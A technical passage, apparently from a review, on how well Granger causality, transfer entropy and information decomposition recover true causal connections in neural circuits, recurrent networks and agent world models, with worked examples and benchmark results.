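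Tehrani-Saleh and Adami reply that the problem lies in Shannon's mutual information, not in the formula for TE. Mutual information relates two variables at a time, so any measure built on pairs will miss a dependence among three. This is a good answer for the two-input gate, where conditioning on the other input is enough to reveal the influence. It is weaker for the feedback example, where TE already conditions on y's past and the dispute is over how to divide the credit.

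Missing an influence seems the more serious of the two errors. In the feedback example, flipping x does flip the next y, so it is correct to read the 1 bit as a sign that x matters. But screening components in pairs and dropping those with zero TE would remove both inputs of an XOR gate, which are the only things that affect its output.

Schreiber's first demonstration of TE showed joint influence. He simulated a chain of simple chaotic equations and recorded each site as 0 or 1. A site's next state was a noisy XOR of its own and its neighbour's previous states, tending to be 0 when they had matched and 1 when they had differed. The delayed mutual information between neighbours was zero and TE was positive, so all of that TE was joint.

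### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed partial information decomposition, which can separate the contributions that TE adds together. It splits the information two sources provide about a target into a redundant part available from either source, a part unique to each source, and a synergistic part available only from the combination. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Two copies of an unencrypted letter would be redundant.

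Writing R, U and S for the three kinds, the parts have to satisfy

$$I(z;x,y) = R + U_x + U_y + S, \qquad I(z;x) = R + U_x, \qquad I(z;y) = R + U_y$$

Subtracting the last equation from the first gives $I(z;x\mid y) = U_x + S$. Conditioning on y removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. When y is the target's own past, $I(z;x\mid y)$ is TE.

These are three equations with four unknowns, so someone has to define one of the parts. Williams and Beer defined redundancy: for each possible value of the target, take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two sources give about it, then average. For XOR, any definition that never lets a part go negative must give 1 bit of synergy and nothing else, because each input alone gives zero. For AND, even such definitions disagree:

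| Rule | Redundant | Unique to x | Unique to y | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer's minimum | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No redundancy between independent inputs | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 |

*Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports the first row. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues for the second, on the ground that two inputs with no information about each other cannot share information about anything else. The case for the first row is that x = 0 alone determines that the output is 0, and so does y = 0, so the inputs overlap in what they reveal about the output even though the coins are independent. Williams and Beer's rule also gives an awkward result when the target simply records both coins, because it finds 1 bit of redundancy though each coin gives a different fact. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed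 measures, with no consensus, and show that some of the properties people want from a measure contradict each other. The sum of unique and synergistic information, which is conditional TE, is 0.5 bit in both rows, but a result that depends on how that sum is split should name the rule used.

*Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) applies the decomposition to TE, splitting it into unique influence, which does not depend on the target's state, and synergistic influence, which does. A target that always copies its source and one that flips whenever its source is 1 both have a TE of 1 bit, but the influence is all unique in the first case and all synergistic in the second. A gated recurrent module, whose current state determines how much of the input gets in, would probably have some of each.

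They also reanalysed recordings of a sleeping patient with apnoea, in which Schreiber had found more TE from heart rate to breathing than in the reverse direction. By their rule, the transfer was entirely state-dependent. Heart rate had its largest effect on the forecast of breathing when the chest was nearly empty and almost none when it was half full.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If two sources always agree and the target copies one of them, conditional TE from each is zero, and recordings of the three cannot show which one the target copies. Strong but imperfect correlation has a weaker version of this effect. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) works it out for linear systems by comparing GC with the response to a typical fluctuation in the source, calculated from the system's own equations.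 With two variables and one lag, GC is smaller than that response by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between source and target, so a correlation of 0.9 makes it 81% smaller. In brain scans of ten people, the shortfall in a fitted linear model was 39.4% when GC was conditioned on the target alone and 73.0% when it was also conditioned on all the other recorded regions.

Cattafesta and colleagues prove that further conditioning can only widen this gap. This does not contradict the addition example, where conditioning on w raised TE from 0.29 to 0.5 bit. They hold the noise at the level of the complete model throughout, whereas an analyst with no record of w has to count w as noise.

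### The decomposition on recurrent networks

Hidden states are continuous, but most decomposition measures were made for discrete or Gaussian variables. *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues, 2021) presents an estimator for continuous variables in general, with tests on two kinds of recurrent network.

Pakman and colleagues analyzed a simulated network with random weights, in which three neurons with chaotic dynamics sent one-way signals to a group of 100. They left 97 of the 100 out of the analysis to imitate unrecorded neurons. For every pair of neurons, they decomposed the information that the two present states gave about the next state of one of them. The unique and synergistic parts added up to the separately estimated transfer entropy (TE), within estimation error. TE alone recovered which group influenced which. The decomposition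 also showed that this influence was purely synergistic, meaning that a driving neuron's state helped predict a receiving neuron's next state only in combination with the receiving neuron's own present state.

The other networks had learned a generalised XOR task. The inputs were points from 4, 6, 8 or 10 clusters arranged in a circle, with alternating labels, so no straight line separates the two classes. Each network had five recurrent hidden neurons, received a point at step 0 and had to output its label at step 10. According to their appendix, Pakman and colleagues trained five networks for each number of clusters and ran 1,000 test points through each network. They decomposed the information that pairs of hidden neurons carried about the network's output, so the result is not a decomposition of TE between the neurons.

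Harder tasks raised all three kinds of information on average, but networks trained on the same task differed a lot in their balance of synergy and unique information. In some, one neuron could classify a large part of the input space by itself. In a network trained on ten clusters, one hidden neuron had unique information of 1.74, compared with 0.38 or less for each of the other four. Networks with more synergy had no such neuron and relied on combinations of neurons. TE corresponds to the information that one neuron gives when its partner is already known. This is the sum of unique information and synergy, so it could be the same in both types of network. Pakman and colleagues checked this interpretation against plots of which inputs activate each neuron, but did not remove neurons to see which ones the network needed.

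Their estimator takes single numbers as sources and targets, though they say it extends to more dimensions. To apply it to two modules with hundreds of units each, a researcher would have to extend it or reduce each module to one summary number.

### The cost of looking for joint influence

The number of parts in a full decomposition grows with the Dedekind numbers. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give 7,828,352. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that the synergistic parts account for much of this growth. Grouping the inputs reduces the number of sources. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025), which studies networks that store patterns, treats each neuron as having two sources, the input from all the other neurons and the pattern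 it should learn. Likewise, treating a module's whole hidden state as one source captures any synergy among the module's units but cannot show which units are involved.

Without grouping, a search over conditional TE has to test combinations of sources, and one target among 1,024 units has 522,753 possible pairs and about 178 million triples. Adding sources one at a time and keeping only those that help would take much less computation, but it fails on XOR, because neither input helps until the other is included.

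Conditioning on many components also requires a lot of data. Suppose every variable is binary and the calculation conditions on the target's last state and five other components, which gives 64 possible contexts. With 1,000 observations, the average estimate of conditional TE between two unrelated series is already about 0.05 bit rather than zero. Conditioning on ten other components gives 2,048 contexts, so most occur once or never. A context that occurs once has only one recorded outcome, which looks perfectly predictable with or without the source, so the estimate shrinks towards zero whatever the true influence is. Schreiber saw the same effect in the heart and breathing data when he made the resolution too fine, and he put off one analysis because conditioning on many variables posed "immense numerical problems".

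## When better prediction does not mean a causal effect

Suppose a researcher has so much data that the estimates of Granger causality (GC) and transfer entropy (TE) are exact, and X's past improves the prediction of Y. It is tempting to conclude that changing X would change Y. That conclusion needs four more premises:

- No unrecorded factor drives both X and Y.
- The recording is at least as fine in time as the interaction.
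- The forecast uses enough of Y's own history.
- The model can express how the variables depend on one another.

X can also affect Y without improving predictions of Y if another influence cancels X's effect or if Y's own past already determines what X will contribute.

### A driver that nobody recorded

Let u be white noise with variance 1 that reaches x after one step and y after two:

$$x(t) = u(t-1) + \varepsilon_x(t) \qquad y(t) = u(t-2) + \varepsilon_y(t)$$

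Both noise terms have variance 0.25, and x has no effect on y. The past of y doesn't help predict y, so the error variance without x is 1.25. But x(t−1) contains u(t−2), the driver value that reaches y at time t. The best forecast of y(t) is 0.8 x(t−1), with an error variance of 0.45, so F from x to y is ln(1.25/0.45) ≈ 1.02. That is larger than the 0.69 produced by the real connection with c = 1 in the first worked example. Setting x to any value would not change y, even though F from y to x is zero and the result looks like a clear one-way influence. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes the same effect for TE, with the apparent transfer running from the series that receives the driver sooner to the one that receives it later.

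Conditioning on u removes the false arrow, but conditioning on a noisy record of u only shrinks it. If the noise has variance 0.25, F from x to y conditional on that record is still 0.22. The model must also have the right form. If x and y both depend on the square of u, including u in a linear model does not shrink the false arrow at all. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* tests a remedy on simulated data in which recorded drivers act nonlinearly. The method uses machine learning to predict each series from the drivers, subtracts the prediction, and then looks for arrows in what remains. About 5% of the arrows this method found were false, compared with 13% for a plain autoregressive model.

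In a trained network, the researcher can log the input and every state, so common drivers need not be hidden. The researcher can still miss one by leaving the input out of the analysis or compressing the states too much. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the obvious common driver is the puzzle, which the fast module reads at every step. Agents that share a prompt or an underlying model also have common drivers, but these are harder to record.

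Comparing several environments may help when the driver cannot be measured. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) treats each apparent weight as the sum of a real part and a part due to hidden drivers. Comparing environments cannot separate the two parts if both are the same in every environment, so the method uses interventions that change the real part in fewer than half of them. It assumes that interventions change only existing connections, so a weight that changes must belong to a real connection.

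This limit applies to the comparison of environments, and other approaches can work without that comparison. In *Necessary and sufficient conditions for causal feature selection in time series*, Mastakouri, Schölkopf and Janzing (2020) show that two independence tests per candidate are enough to decide whether it causes a target, even with hidden variables. The result assumes certain restrictions on the causal graph, which anyone using it has to justify.

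### Missing steps

An unrecorded intermediary causes a smaller error than an unrecorded driver. In the earlier chain, where x affects z and z affects y, F from x to y is 0.41 when z is not recorded, and setting x really would change y. The researcher's only mistake is to treat the influence as direct. That mistake matters to someone who wants to repair the faulty part, because that part may be z.

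Coarse sampling can produce the same mistake even when z is recorded. Suppose the researcher logs the chain only every second step. Each logged value of z depends on x one step earlier, which was not logged, so F from x to z is zero. F from z to y is zero for the same reason. But y depends on x two steps earlier, so F from x to y is 0.41 even conditional on z. The analysis therefore shows a direct connection from x to y that doesn't exist and misses the real ones from x to z and from z to y. Logging a recurrent network's state only at the end of each cycle risks this error.

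Coarse recording can also make one component appear to influence another when it has no effect. *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016) reviews a long literature on this false Granger causality, though it does not arise in the simple model the paper analyses. Recordings of brain activity from outside the skull are noisy and mix signals from different sources. *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) warns that the estimated direction in such recordings can change between time windows or trials and depend heavily on the chosen lag.

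### Two variables that copy each other

Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, start from two fair coin tosses, and copy each other at every step, so that x(t+1) = y(t) and y(t+1) = x(t). Flipping x always flips y one step later. With one step of history, transfer entropy (TE) from x to y is 1 bit, because x(t) determines y(t+1) and y(t) does not help predict it. With two steps, TE is 0, because y(t+1) = x(t) = y(t−1), so y's own past already determines y(t+1).

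One step of history gives the right answer here, but it would give the wrong answer for a second system in which y repeats its own value from two steps earlier and x copies y. Flipping x in that system does nothing to y. Both systems produce the same records, so TE is 1 bit with one step of history and 0 with two in each, and no history length is right for both.

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) compares a system in which x and y copy each other at every step with one in which each inverts its own value at every step and they never interact. If x and y start with opposite values, both systems produce identical records, and transfer entropy is zero in both.

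Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, concede that perfect copying is a somewhat unfair test, since no amount of observation could distinguish it from self-inversion. So they let each copy be wrong with a small probability. It is then possible to tell from the records who copies whom, but TE is still a poor measure of the influence. The table gives values from their formulas. Causal strength here is the information that y's next value shares with the value of x it copies.

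| Share of copies that go wrong | TE from x to y (bits) | Causal strength (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As the copying becomes more reliable, x has more control over y and TE falls towards zero. In a linear version with Gaussian noise, TE approaches 0.5 bit as the noise shrinks, while causal strength grows without limit.

Trained networks usually resemble the noiseless system, because the variation in their records comes from the puzzles and not from the updates. If the slow state is different for every puzzle after a few updates, as is likely for a vector of hundreds of numbers, that state determines the rest of the run. A perfect forecaster could then predict the slow module's later states without the fast module, even though the slow module reads the fast state at every update. If an approximate forecasting model still gives a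 positive F, part of it comes from the model's errors. This problem is less severe for agents because language models choose words with some randomness.

F can also miss a real effect when another influence cancels it, as in the house with the good thermostat. Let w be the weather's effect on the room and x the boiler's, with y(t+1) = w(t) + x(t) + noise, where w and the noise have variance 1. A perfect controller sets x(t) = −w(t), so y is pure noise and F from x to y is zero, yet holding x at 0 would double the variance of y. Conditioning on w doesn't help, because x is an exact function of w and adds no information. If the controller makes small errors with variance 0.01, F conditional on w rises only to about 0.01.

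### What GC can establish with complete records

Under some conditions, GC does recover the causal graph. *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models* (2012) defines two kinds of graph. The full time graph has a node for every variable at every time step. The summary graph has one node per series, with an arrow from X to Y if some past value of X directly affects Y. The lecture slides *Time Series* (Wünsche, 2024) give a theorem for systems without instantaneous effects, in which every value depends only on earlier ones. In these systems, the results of conditional GC match the arrows of the summary graph if the record includes every common driver, the system is faithful, and the test can detect any form of dependence, including the joint kind in an XOR gate. Faithful means that variables are independent only where the graph requires it, and not because effects happen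 to cancel or copies happen to coincide.

With complete records and full histories, if X's past improves the prediction of Y, an arrow must lead from X to Y. Without that arrow, every route from X's past to Y's present would pass through the past of Y or of another recorded series, and conditioning on those pasts would block it. A lack of improvement proves that there is no arrow only if the system is faithful, and neither the copying system nor the thermostat is. *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) proves, without assuming faithfulness, that GC and arrows match under three axioms about the causal model, and it allows confounding among the candidate causes. The copying system must violate one of those axioms, because x causes y there without any GC.

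For a trained network, the implication that holds without faithfulness is of limited use. It establishes that a connection exists, which the weights already show, but not how large the effect is.

Modules need extra care because each one is a group of variables. Suppose one unit of module B takes input from module A, and a different unit of B sends output to module C. Then module A affects module B and module B affects module C, but changing A has no effect on C. *Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (2023) shows that groups can easily violate faithfulness even when there are no instantaneous effects and every variable depends on its own past.

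Researchers can sometimes compute the size of an effect from records too. *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models* (Eichler and Didelez, 2012) gives graphical rules for when this is possible in time series, modelled on the back-door criterion. A set of recorded variables meets that criterion if none of them is an effect of X and together they block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. The researcher predicts Y from X separately for each combination of these variables' values, then averages the predictions, weighted by how often each combination occurs. In the common-driver example, adjusting for u correctly shows that x has no effect. The calculation needs records of every relevant combination of values, and some combinations never occur when one variable copies another perfectly.

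### Information transfer and causal effect as separate quantities

Ay and Polani start from the way hydrologists follow a river underground. They add a dye that the water does not normally contain and see where it comes out. The equivalent for information is to set X from outside, and the resulting measure is information flow:

$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid do(x)) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, p(y \mid do(x'))}$$

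Here p(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x, which can differ from its probability when X happens to equal x. The formula gives the mutual information X and Y would have if an experimenter assigned X's values at random, with their usual frequencies. This information is 1 bit for mutual copying and 0 for self-inversion. The equivalent for continuous variables is also 0 in the common-driver example. A second version also holds other variables fixed.

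Ay and Polani also show that information flow can depend heavily on situations that never arise. A coin toss w has two copies, x and y. In one system, z copies x. In the other, z copies x if x and y agree, and otherwise z is a new coin toss. Since x and y always agree, the two systems produce the same records. When an experimenter holds y fixed, the information flow from x to z is 1 bit in the first system and 0.31 bit in the second.

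*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (Lizier and Prokopenko, 2008) argues that TE and information flow are both correct but measure different things. The paper compares them on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and update by a fixed rule from their own state and those of their two neighbours. Under rule 54, most of the row repeats a background pattern, and moving patterns called gliders cross it. With 16 steps of history, TE from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.080 bit, or 0.193 bit when also conditioned on the target cell's other neighbour. Information flow was 0.523 bit.

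Most of the difference comes from the background. Its longest sequences repeat every four steps. A single cell with two states could not sustain that cycle alone, so the cells depend on one another throughout. But each cell's past predicts its future almost perfectly, so TE there is close to zero. TE is high at the gliders, where something arrives that the cell's past did not predict. Information flow is about equally strong in both places because the same rule operates everywhere.

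When Lizier and Prokopenko cut the history to one step and kept the conditioning, TE was 0.521 bit, almost the same as information flow. They suggest this measure as the next best option when intervention is impossible, provided the history includes exactly those past states that feed directly into the next one. This rule gives the correct 1 bit in the copying system. It also gives the correct 0 bits in the system where y repeats its value from two steps earlier, but choosing the right history there requires already knowing that y works this way.

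Researchers know that each update in a recurrent network reads only the latest hidden states. Transfer entropy (TE) with one step of history, conditional on the other inputs, is therefore a better guide to effects between modules than TE with a long history. One-step TE still fails if the slow state alone identifies the puzzle.

Lizier and Prokopenko also found positive TE over a single step between cells two places apart, although influence can travel only one place per step. They recommend first using interventions to find the causes, then applying TE only to those. This seems right for finding where new information enters a system, but someone deciding which module to repair needs to know the causal effect.

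Janzing and colleagues criticise transfer entropy more strongly and propose replacing it with a measure of what happens when someone cuts a connection. The receiving end gets random draws from the source's usual values instead of the real signal, and causal strength is the distance in bits between the system's behaviour before and after the cut. In their example, older people request a vaccine more often, and it works less well for them. Cutting the connection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of people's age or wishes.

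When a target has two causes, they prove that the strength of one equals its conditional mutual information with the target plus a second term that is never negative. The second term is zero if the causes are independent. If one cause is nearly a copy of the other, the conditional information is close to zero and the second term makes up almost all of the strength. Cattafesta and colleagues calculated the same kind of shortfall for GC when source and target are correlated.

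Janzing and colleagues also object to Ay and Polani's measure. Suppose y depends on both x and z, and x is a copy of z. Fixing z also fixes x, so the information flow from x to y is zero. If z is the copy of x instead, x can still vary when the experimenter fixes z, so the flow may be positive, although the observed data and the way y responds to its inputs are the same. Janzing and colleagues think the strength of a connection should not depend on how the two inputs came to agree, but they accept that the right measure may depend on its purpose.

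Cutting connections one at a time can miss influence that several connections carry redundantly. If a receiver takes a majority vote over five copies of a bit, cutting any two connections changes nothing, while cutting all five removes the whole bit. Defining influence by cutting connections also requires a known causal graph and assumes no hidden common causes, so the graph has to be found some other way.

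### Agents that predict well and act on wrong predictions

The difference between prediction and effect also matters for AI agents that plan their actions. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) studies agents that operate several connected modules, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. These agents often use a world model, which predicts the state that will follow an action. If an agent learns from logs that shipping usually follows a payment update, it may expect shipping to follow when it makes the update itself. That expectation can be wrong if a hidden factor caused both the updates and the shipping in the logs.

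In the common-driver example, a forecaster trained on the records predicts 0.8x. If someone sets x to 2, it forecasts 1.6, but y still averages 0. The expected squared error is then 1.25 + 1.6² = 3.81, against 0.45 on the records. A forecaster that ignored x would have an error of 1.25, so the variable that most improved prediction on the records makes it worse after the intervention.

Song and Cai prove a general version for linear systems with Gaussian noise. After an intervention, even the best possible predictor learned from observation has an error at least proportional to the square of the hidden factor's strength, and more observational data cannot reduce it. In their simulation, the error of a model trained on observed sequences rose from 0.043 without a hidden factor to 16.309 at the strongest setting, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. Because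 the second model was given the structure, this comparison measures the error caused by the hidden factor, not the difficulty of finding the structure.

The gap between the two models grew from 1.26 to 4.76 as they predicted further ahead. It shrank by about half when the recorded action revealed more of the hidden factor. The gap also tended to widen with longer chains of modules, but unevenly. It was 3.39 at depth 1, 4.12 at depth 4 and 3.31 at depth 6.

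Having the correct causal graph helped agents much less in complete tasks. On 134 simulated household tasks, agents given the graph succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for agents with a sequence model and 41.8% for agents with no world model. Song and Cai's full method, which also uses causal predictions to check and revise the agent's actions, reached 49.6%.

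## How often these methods recover wiring that is already known

Song and Cai gave their agents the correct causal graph. A researcher who has only recordings must infer the graph and usually can't check the result. But the builder of a simulated network knows every connection, so a researcher can record the network's activity, draw an arrow wherever Granger causality or transfer entropy is large enough, and count the mistakes.

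The hit rate is the share of real connections that a method marks with an arrow, and the false-alarm rate is the share of absent connections that it marks. Precision is the share of arrows that mark real connections. Suppose 10 of 100 possible connections exist, and a method draws arrows for 8 of those 10 and for 9 of the other 90. Its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is only 10%, but 9 of its 17 arrows are wrong, so its precision is 47%.

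### Sixteen neurons and complete recordings

After working out TE for single logic gates, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested it on whole networks. Each network had 16 neurons with values of 0 or 1, and two-input gates that computed the next values from the current ones. They evolved the networks for 10,000 generations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the better performers with random changes.

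In the motion detection task, two neighbouring sensors receive a stimulus at two successive moments, and the network must report whether it moved one way, the other way or neither. In the sound localisation task, two sensors represent the ears, and the network must use the delay between them to pick one of five directions. Out of 100 evolutionary runs per task, 98 produced a perfect motion detector and 71 a perfect sound localiser.

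Tehrani-Saleh and Adami calculated transfer entropy (TE) for every pair of neurons and drew an arrow wherever it was above zero. Unlike biological recordings, theirs contained no noise and covered every neuron and every possible input. One step of history was enough because each network's next state depends only on its current state.

A diagram of the gates would overstate the influence between neurons, because some gates always output 0 and several gates can write to the same neuron in a way that makes one of the inputs irrelevant. So the researchers wrote out a table of all 65,536 possible network states, derived each neuron's next value as a logical function of the others, and kept only the inputs that affect that value. They still call the result an approximate ground truth.

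| | Motion detection | Sound localisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 69.8% | 80.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.4% | 15.0% |
| Hits per network | 13.1 | 21.5 |
| False alarms per network | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Precision (from the two rows above) | 46% | 38% |

In both tasks, more than half of the arrows were wrong.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami attribute the missed connections to gates such as XOR, where the influence of each input can't be detected on its own. From the mix of gates the networks needed, they calculated that pairwise TEs would leave out 1.33 of the 4.64 bits passing through the gates in motion detection, and 2.39 of 6.34 bits in sound localisation. The sound localisers still had the higher hit rate. A large error in the amount of influence need not cause any misses, because any TE above zero counted as a connection, and a gate such as AND lowers the TE from each input without bringing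 it to zero.

The recordings could also miss connections because a network's neurons may not go through every possible combination of states, even when the network receives every possible input. A neuron that stayed at 0 throughout would have zero transfer entropy to everything, whatever its connections.

Some of the falsely inferred connections were backwards, pointing from a neuron to one that sends it input. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami explain that a periodic signal can create accidental correlations that produce this error. Pairwise transfer entropy also does not control for common drivers, such as a sensor whose signal reaches two neurons one time step apart.

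### Rare connections and false alarms

TE drew more false arrows than real ones in a typical motion detector, despite a false-alarm rate of only 6.4%, because real connections are rare. Sixteen neurons form 256 ordered pairs, counting each neuron's influence on itself. Dividing the number of hits by the hit rate gives about 19 real connections, which leaves about 237 absent ones. TE found 13 of the real connections (70%) and drew 15 false arrows (6.4% of the absent ones). A typical sound localiser had about 27 real connections and 229 absent ones.

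If π is the share of possible connections that exist, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

For motion detection, a randomly placed arrow would be right about 7% of the time (π = 0.073). An arrow from transfer entropy (TE) was right 46% of the time, which makes it worth checking but not reliable enough to accept unchecked. To reach 90% precision with the same hit rate, the false-positive rate f would have to fall from 6.4% to 0.6%, or one or two false arrows per network.

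This problem grows with the size of the network if each neuron keeps roughly the same number of partners. Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, simulated 512 neurons growing on a surface divided into 64 small squares, a layout that biologists use for real cultures. Narrow channels join the squares, so short axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) mostly connect neighbours. Only 1% of possible connections were present with the shortest axons, and 4% with the longest. At 1%, there are about 2,600 real connections and 259,000 absent ones, so a method that wrongly reported 1% of the absent connections would produce about as many false connections as there are real ones to find.

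Barjuan and colleagues therefore report precision alongside the hit rate. They used a version of TE designed for spikes, the brief pulses that neurons send, and drew an arrow wherever a pair's value was 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations above the average for all pairs. The table gives their best values across many simulation settings, for the loosest and strictest thresholds.

| Mean axon length | Hit rate, loose | Hit rate, strict | Precision, loose | Precision, strict |
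|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 90% | 74% | 16% | 43% |
| 0.7 mm | 87% | 62% | 19% | 47% |
| 1.5 mm | 77% | 43% | 23% | 53% |
| 3.0 mm | 66% | 26% | 22% | 48% |

The best hit rate and the best precision in each row can come from different settings, so a single recording may not achieve both. Even in the best case, about half of the arrows were wrong with the strict threshold, and at least three quarters were wrong with the loose one. Someone who did not know the wiring would also struggle to choose a threshold. Even the strict threshold gave more arrows than there were connections when axons were shortest, but it gave fewer on average for the two longest axon lengths.

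It helps to know which rate a published score for one of these methods uses. The ranking score that Tank and colleagues used, for example, does not change with the number of absent connections. A method that scores 90% can therefore have high precision in a dense network and low precision in a sparse one.

In every setting of the simulated cultures, the inferred networks contained too many pairs of neurons with arrows in both directions. Between 15% and 26% of the real connections ran both ways, depending on axon length. So when this kind of analysis finds that two neurons influence each other, one of the two arrows may well be false.

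### Which connections the activity reveals

A recording can reveal a connection only if signals pass through it. Asadpour and Wong-Lin found this in their simulated network for choosing between left and right, where Granger causality (GC) worked on hard choices but not on easy ones. The network has two sensorimotor units that gather evidence for left and right, two motor units that carry out the choice, an inhibitory unit and a unit that registers uncertainty.

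The sensorimotor units compete until one reaches a threshold, the inhibitory and uncertainty units switch on briefly, and then the motor units compete. Because the connections are not all active at the same time, Asadpour and Wong-Lin computed conditional GC in short sliding windows. They aligned the trials once on the start of the stimulus and once on the moment of decision, and analysed correct and wrong choices separately.

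With 2,000 trials per difficulty level, a window of 100 milliseconds revealed connections that longer windows did not, and the regression failed in windows shorter than 75 milliseconds. Granger causality between the inhibitory and uncertainty units was below 0.5 in correct trials and about 1.9 in wrong ones. Right was always the correct answer, and these two units influenced the left sensorimotor unit more strongly in correct trials and the right one more strongly in wrong trials. The link from the right sensorimotor unit to its motor unit appeared only in correct trials, while the link from the inhibitory unit to the left sensorimotor unit at the moment of decision appeared only in wrong ones. Combining all the detected connections recovered most of the wiring.

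Asadpour and Wong-Lin attribute the missing connections to low activity and most of the false ones to indirect influence. Although they recorded all six units, conditioning on the intermediary units may not have removed all the indirect influence, because a linear model removes only the influence it can describe and these units are strongly nonlinear. Averaging the recordings over 50 milliseconds could also have left some in place, because it blurs the order in which units act.

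Combining analyses also accumulates false arrows, because each analysis adds its own. Asadpour and Wong-Lin compare the combined diagram with the original one but do not report rates, so it is hard to tell how many false arrows combining added. Because they knew the wiring, they could also see which windows and difficulty levels brought out the right connections. A researcher studying an unfamiliar network could follow the same procedure but would not know whether it had worked.

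Barjuan and colleagues varied the activity more systematically by changing the strength of the excitatory connections and the amount of background noise, which makes neurons fire on their own. They simulated 200 seconds at each setting. With weak connections and a lot of noise, neurons fire mostly at random and hardly affect one another. With strong connections and little noise, the whole culture fires in bursts, and almost any neuron's activity helps predict almost any other's. The best balance of hit rate and precision came at intermediate settings.

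Varied activity may help identify settings where recovery is good when the wiring is unknown. Barjuan and colleagues measured this variety by how evenly the share of active neurons covered its possible range. For networks with long axons, recovery was best at roughly the settings where variety was greatest. The match was weak for the most modular networks, whose connections stay mostly within a square, so varied activity does not guarantee that the inferred arrows are right in those networks.

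### A circuit that keeps time

Like bursts, a steady rhythm is a kind of coordinated activity that misleads these methods. In the crab circuit where Kispersky and colleagues found a false arrow from the PY to the PD neurons, three types of neuron fire in the order PD, LP, PY. The GC arrows formed a ring in that order, from PD to LP to PY and back to PD. In the actual circuit, PD and LP connect to each other, LP and PY connect to each other, and PD connects to PY. GC thus found two of these five connections, missed three and added one that does not exist.

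The length of history mattered here, as it did for the two variables that copy each other. Kispersky and colleagues used 400 milliseconds, about 40% of one cycle. They explain that with a history covering a whole cycle, each neuron's own past would predict its future so well that the other neurons could add nothing to the prediction. A longer history can therefore remove true arrows along with the false one in a rhythmic system.

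To test whether the rhythm caused the false arrow from PY to PD, they simulated three neurons with the crab's wiring but made them fire irregularly. GC found four of the five connections and narrowly missed the fifth (p = 0.06). It gave no significant arrow from the neuron in PY's place to the one in PD's. They then simulated 84 versions of the rhythmic circuit, none of which had a connection from PY to PD. The false arrow was weaker on average in the 55 versions with an abnormal rhythm than in the 29 with a normal one (mean GC of 0.15 versus 0.22), but it did not disappear.

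In their commentary *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, Srinivasan and Stevens (2011) offer a broader explanation. Brains contain redundant neurons because they must keep working when parts fail, and Srinivasan and Stevens expect GC to report nonexistent connections in any network with such redundancy. They think the problem is probably worse in vertebrates than in crabs. The experiments support the narrower explanation more firmly, because the false connection disappeared from the GC results when Kispersky and colleagues changed the rhythm and left the wiring alone, whereas nobody varied the amount of redundancy.

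Wiring can still be recovered from a rhythmic circuit. *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains* presents a version of TE that uses exact spike times, and reports that it correctly inferred the relationships in a simulation of the same crab circuit. Kispersky and colleagues had smoothed the spikes into a firing rate and fitted linear models to it, which may have caused some of their errors.

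### Strength of connection and strength of arrow

In simple artificial data, stronger connections have larger GC values. Kispersky and colleagues generated pairs of random signals in which one followed the other after 200 milliseconds. GC was about 0.1 when the correlation between the signals was 20%, and about 1.06 when it was 80%. GC was nearly the same for negative correlations as for positive ones.

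The relationship disappeared in the 84 simulated crab circuits, where differences in connection strength accounted for at most 5% of the variation in GC for each of the five real connections. Kispersky and colleagues explain that GC combines the strength of the input with the responsiveness of the receiving neuron. These circuits produce similar rhythms with very different components, so a weak connection to an excitable neuron can have the same effect as a strong connection to a less excitable one. Ranking the connections by GC would reveal little about which had the largest weights, though it might still indicate which mattered most to the rhythm.

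### Fast correlations and accurate reconstruction

The most accurate recovery came from the method in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (Wakhloo and Mizera, 2026), which uses neither GC nor TE. It starts from correlations between pairs of neurons and examines how much each path through the network contributes to them at each frequency. Neurons respond slowly to their input, so fast fluctuations fade as they pass through a neuron, and they fade twice along a path with two connections.

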